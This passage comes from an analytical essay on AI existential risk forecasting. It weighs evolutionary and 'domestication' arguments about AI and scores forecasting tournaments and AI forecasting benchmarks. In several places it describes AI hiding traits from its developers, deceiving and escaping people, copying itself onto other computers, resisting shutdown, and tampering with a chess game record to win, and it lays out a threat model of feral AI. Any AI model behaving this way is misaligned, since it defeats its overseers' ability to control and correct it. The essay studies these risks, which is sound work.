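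One reply is that natural selection will act on AI anyway. It requires only that individuals vary, pass on their traits, and differ in how much they survive and multiply. Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that AI systems will meet these conditions as companies compete to build and copy them. He thinks competition would also weaken safety measures, so the AI systems that spread most would tend to be selfish.

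Boudry and Friederich answer that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders don't let dogs that bite people reproduce, so most breeds have become gentler. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and so far developers decide which AI models to train, release and retire. GPT-5 did not come about because GPT-4 outcompeted other models in the wild. The two philosophers add that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

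Boudry and Friederich are right that market competition alone doesn't make AI selfish, but AI could acquire dangerous aims in other ways. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek both even if it had no evolutionary history. Boudry and Friederich leave that argument aside in their paper, and Boudry has since called it weak. A system might also learn what its developers are selecting for and hide any traits they would remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so natural selection can't explain where those aims came from. Their reply defeats an evolutionary explanation of the danger but, as they acknowledge, doesn't remove the danger.

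In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a different reply to the domestication argument. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they point out that breeding animals for traits such as milk or wool did not make them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which could make it better at deceiving people and escaping them.

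In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample, because they have surpassed every grandmaster and are still no harder to switch off. But a chess program has no information about its operators or the computer it runs on. General-purpose models have a good deal of information about both, and some of them have altered the record of a chess game when told to win. So chess computers show that skill at one task doesn't bring a desire for power, but they don't rule out that general intelligence could make a system harder to control.

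Müller and his co-authors also doubt that anyone controls the breeding overall. When a company releases a model publicly for download, thousands of people can copy and modify it, and some will want it to evade filters or attack computers. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and hunters bred dogs without a central plan, and their differing tastes produced many kinds of dog instead of one dangerous kind. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) adds that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare failures. If a model behaved disastrously once in 10 million uses, 100,000 tests would have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion uses would produce about a hundred disasters.

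### If AI escaped

Both sides agree that AI would be much more dangerous if it went *feral*, copying itself without human permission. Selection would then favour the copies that were best at spreading and avoiding removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which language models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Feral AI would need this ability, though the models in the experiment did not evolve it.

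Boudry thinks AI will probably go feral at some point but doubts this would end humanity. Neither computer viruses nor antivirus software has gained a lasting advantage in decades, and parasites rarely kill off all their hosts. He admits that the megafauna are an exception, but says they were "several large and dumb animals" facing a uniquely clever species, whereas feral AI would face well-behaved AI working for people. One of his readers added that feral dogs are still friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI might likewise keep some of its training, at least until selection removed it.

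This is a reasonable case for expecting people to survive, but it requires the defending AI to be trustworthy and about as capable as the escaped AI. If people can't tell whether their own systems are loyal, they are in a weaker position than Boudry assumes.

Suppose someone accepts most of Boudry's case and gives the species class a weight of only 10%, with the other 90% on known extinction risks. Using Freitas-Groff's averages, the chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 6.69% + 0.9 × 0.0054%, or about 0.67%, and nearly all of it comes from the species class. With a weight of 1%, the chance is about 0.07%. Better data on extinct mammals could change both figures, though better data on asteroids would barely affect them. Neither would settle the right weight, which depends on how likely people are to keep deciding which AI systems run and which get copied.

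## How accurate have forecasts from base rates been on AI?

Freitas-Groff's estimates run to 2070, so nobody can check them yet. But other forecasters have given probabilities for AI developments by much earlier dates, and enough of those dates have passed to show where reasoning from the past has worked or failed.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 80 were *superforecasters*, people who had done exceptionally well at predicting world events, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the superforecasters had shown their accuracy only over short periods, so nobody knew which group to trust about the year 2100. Participants worked alone and then in teams,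 and the tournament rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.4%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

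People who gave low estimates argued that killing everyone, including those in remote places, would be extremely hard, that AI capable of it might be a long way off, and that governments would act after the first serious accidents. People who gave high estimates argued that a system with the wrong aims could deceive its developers and improve itself, and that competition would push companies and countries to take risks. The first group mostly took the outside view and the second group mostly took the inside view, though neither did so consistently.

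### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

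| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be strong evidence if the questions were independent, but they all depended on how quickly language models improved, so the true ratio could be close to that of a single question.

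The experts' advantage may also have come from a general tendency to expect rapid change. They expected more progress than the superforecasters on climate technology too, and there they did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and the experts 600,000. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

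Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. This result supports Hanson's claim that even a crude outside view can beat a detailed inside view. On AI, though, the two rules give very different forecasts. Someone who assumed in 2022 that AI test scores would stay the same would have been badly wrong.

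### Forecasts made since 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Some of the survey's questions are hard to score. According to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It corrected this after readers pointed out that the experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had matched the rapid scenario.

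Other questions, about test scores and revenue, have clearer answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts on several of them, including his own as a member of the panel. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
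| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

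Todd blames part of his error on often guessing halfway between AI's rate of improvement before 2024 and its faster rate since, in case the faster progress was temporary. A cautious forecaster would normally do this, but the faster trend continued. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI progress at METR, made a similar mistake. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she reported that predictions she had made on 14 January for the whole year already looked much too conservative in early March.

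The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Problems, until about 2054. Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

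Some forecasts of AI progress were about right, and others were too fast. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their predictions had been about right on the whole. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander helped to write, was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which later data raised to about 75%. The scenario looks much less accurate when compared with everyday work inside AI companies. Naam calculated that it implied AI could handle tasks over 100 times as long as OpenAI and Google had measured internally.

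Forecasters who extended recent trends have done best at predicting AI systems' test scores, but they can be badly wrong when they treat those scores as a measure of how well AI does ordinary work.

### Can AI forecast better than people?

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). They thought people were already close to the limit that chance imposes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so even a perfect forecaster can do only slightly better.

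At that time, AI was losing easily to professional forecasters. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly matches a team of professionals against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the AI team's scores, where zero means a tie and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
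|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two results are too close to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. Building a good AI system doesn't require a large laboratory, since Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that hobbyists built seven of the ten best ones that season.

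A second test, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, gives similar results. It converts Brier scores to an index with the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) reported scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that one system had ranked above the superforecasters by July on prediction-market questions, which often concern unusual events.

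This comparison is weaker than the Metaculus one because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the human score a snapshot rather than a live competitor. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. In its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters add that many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. They also say that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

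*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) is a forecaster's account of changing his mind about language models. In 2025 he wrote that they could not compete with the best human forecasters. A year later he thought they were close, mainly because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system, for example, read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. He works with a company that builds such systems, which is a reason for some caution about his view.

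Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction had not been disproved as of December 2026, since no test had shown AI meaningfully ahead of trained people. Astral Codex Ten's essay predicts a decisive answer by mid-2028. If AI levels off near the best human scores, that would support the idea that people are close to the limit, and perhaps also Narayanan and Kapoor's similar prediction about persuasion. We would see a tie in two successive seasons whether or not AI levels off.

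AI forecasters have not yet helped much with forecasting AI. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. In a test about a year earlier, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. Governments would need answers to such questions to choose an AI policy.

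### Early predictions of human-level AI

People who expect AI to change everything also have a poor forecasting record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists several wrong predictions by founders of the field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. The same year, the mathematician I. J. Good thought someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010.

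Anyone who dismissed such predictions because earlier ones had failed would have been right for half a century. But a collection of failed predictions can't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the correct ones. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) includes successes too. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, one was right, about the Mathematical Olympiad. However, it covers the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

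It also matters whether a failed prediction was wrong or just early, and how early it was. Someone planning a career or a safety law would plan differently for a delay of one year than for a delay of thirty. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline. Todd found that recent statements by the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, and that anyone who read "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have done well.

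### Past fears of mass unemployment

In a 2015 paper, "The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth", the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth asked whether present fears about machines differ from past ones. English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830. The economist David Ricardo, who had thought that machinery benefited everyone, decided in 1821 that it could seriously harm workers. John Maynard Keynes wrote of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and in 1964 the American government set up a commission on automation.

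None of these periods led to permanent mass unemployment. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth conclude that economists should be careful about predicting the end of work, since even Ricardo misjudged it. But they don't treat the fears as foolish, because many workers lost their trades and the adjustment could be long and painful. They also discuss the opposite worry, that invention is running out. Some economists believed this in the late 1930s, shortly before several decades of unusually fast growth.

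If the predictions of mass unemployment in the 1810s, 1830, the 1930s and the 1960s count as four false alarms, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 chance that the next such prediction is right. That is low enough to doubt the prediction but too high to ignore it, especially if the machines in question can do most kinds of work.

Cautious predictions about AI's effect on the economy have done well so far. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and there have been none. AI Forecast Ledger lists four failed predictions, including one that AI would make radiologists obsolete. A forecaster can be roughly right about how well a machine will read scans and still be wrong about the profession, because reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job.

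### Kokotajlo's picture of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined history of the next five years. He correctly predicted models that reason step by step before answering, training runs costing over $100 million and American export controls on AI chips. He mainly extended trends and asked what would follow from them, and made little use of reference classes.

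He also expected AI to make propaganda and censorship so much more effective that the internet would split into separate territories for rival political camps. This has not happened to nearly the degree he described. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the scenario right about the technology but wrong about its social effects, which they take as support for their view that the social effects don't follow from the technology.

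Their verdict is a little harsh. Export controls are a political response to AI, and Kokotajlo also described lonely people using chatbots for company, which became common. But the pattern fits the other scores. Computing power and test results follow trends that a forecaster can extend, whereas the effect of propaganda depends on how readers, platforms and governments respond. Kokotajlo's essay is also a single case, and it became well known because so much of it came true. Less successful scenarios from 2021 have mostly been forgotten, so his success is weak evidence of how well such scenarios usually do.

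### Why nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe

After the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why people disagreed so much about catastrophe. In the spring of 2023 it brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all of them experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025) is the journal version of the study.

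The participants read each other's arguments and discussed them at length, but neither group changed its views much. They then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to resolve only a small part of their disagreement.

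Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) traces the dispute between the two groups to the long-term future and the burden of proof. They did not mainly disagree about what would happen in the next few years. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before believing in an unprecedented disaster, while the concerned group thought that building something cleverer than people was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise. The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years than for the next century. Over the longer period, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at roughly 30%, and the concerned group put it at roughly 40%.

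The scores on AI's abilities can't resolve the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. Suppose a sceptic reached a 0.12% risk of catastrophe by giving advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a catastrophe a 0.24% chance if it did. After seeing how far forecasters had underestimated AI, the sceptic might raise the chance of arrival to 95%. The risk would then be 0.23%, and the concerned group's figure would still be almost ninety times higher. Most of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is if advanced AI arrives, and no question that has resolved so far measures that.

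The forecasters' records don't help to choose between them either. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risk. The successful predictions of small economic effects were about a period before advanced AI existed, so they are weak evidence of what it would do.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is also very weak evidence for the sceptics. If the concerned group's 20% risk were spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the chance of getting through the first four years without one would be 98.9%, compared with 99.99% on the sceptics' figure. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so someone who started at even odds between the two groups would now give the sceptics a 50.3% chance of being right. If the risk comes mostly after advanced AI arrives, as the concerned group expects,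 the change should be even smaller.
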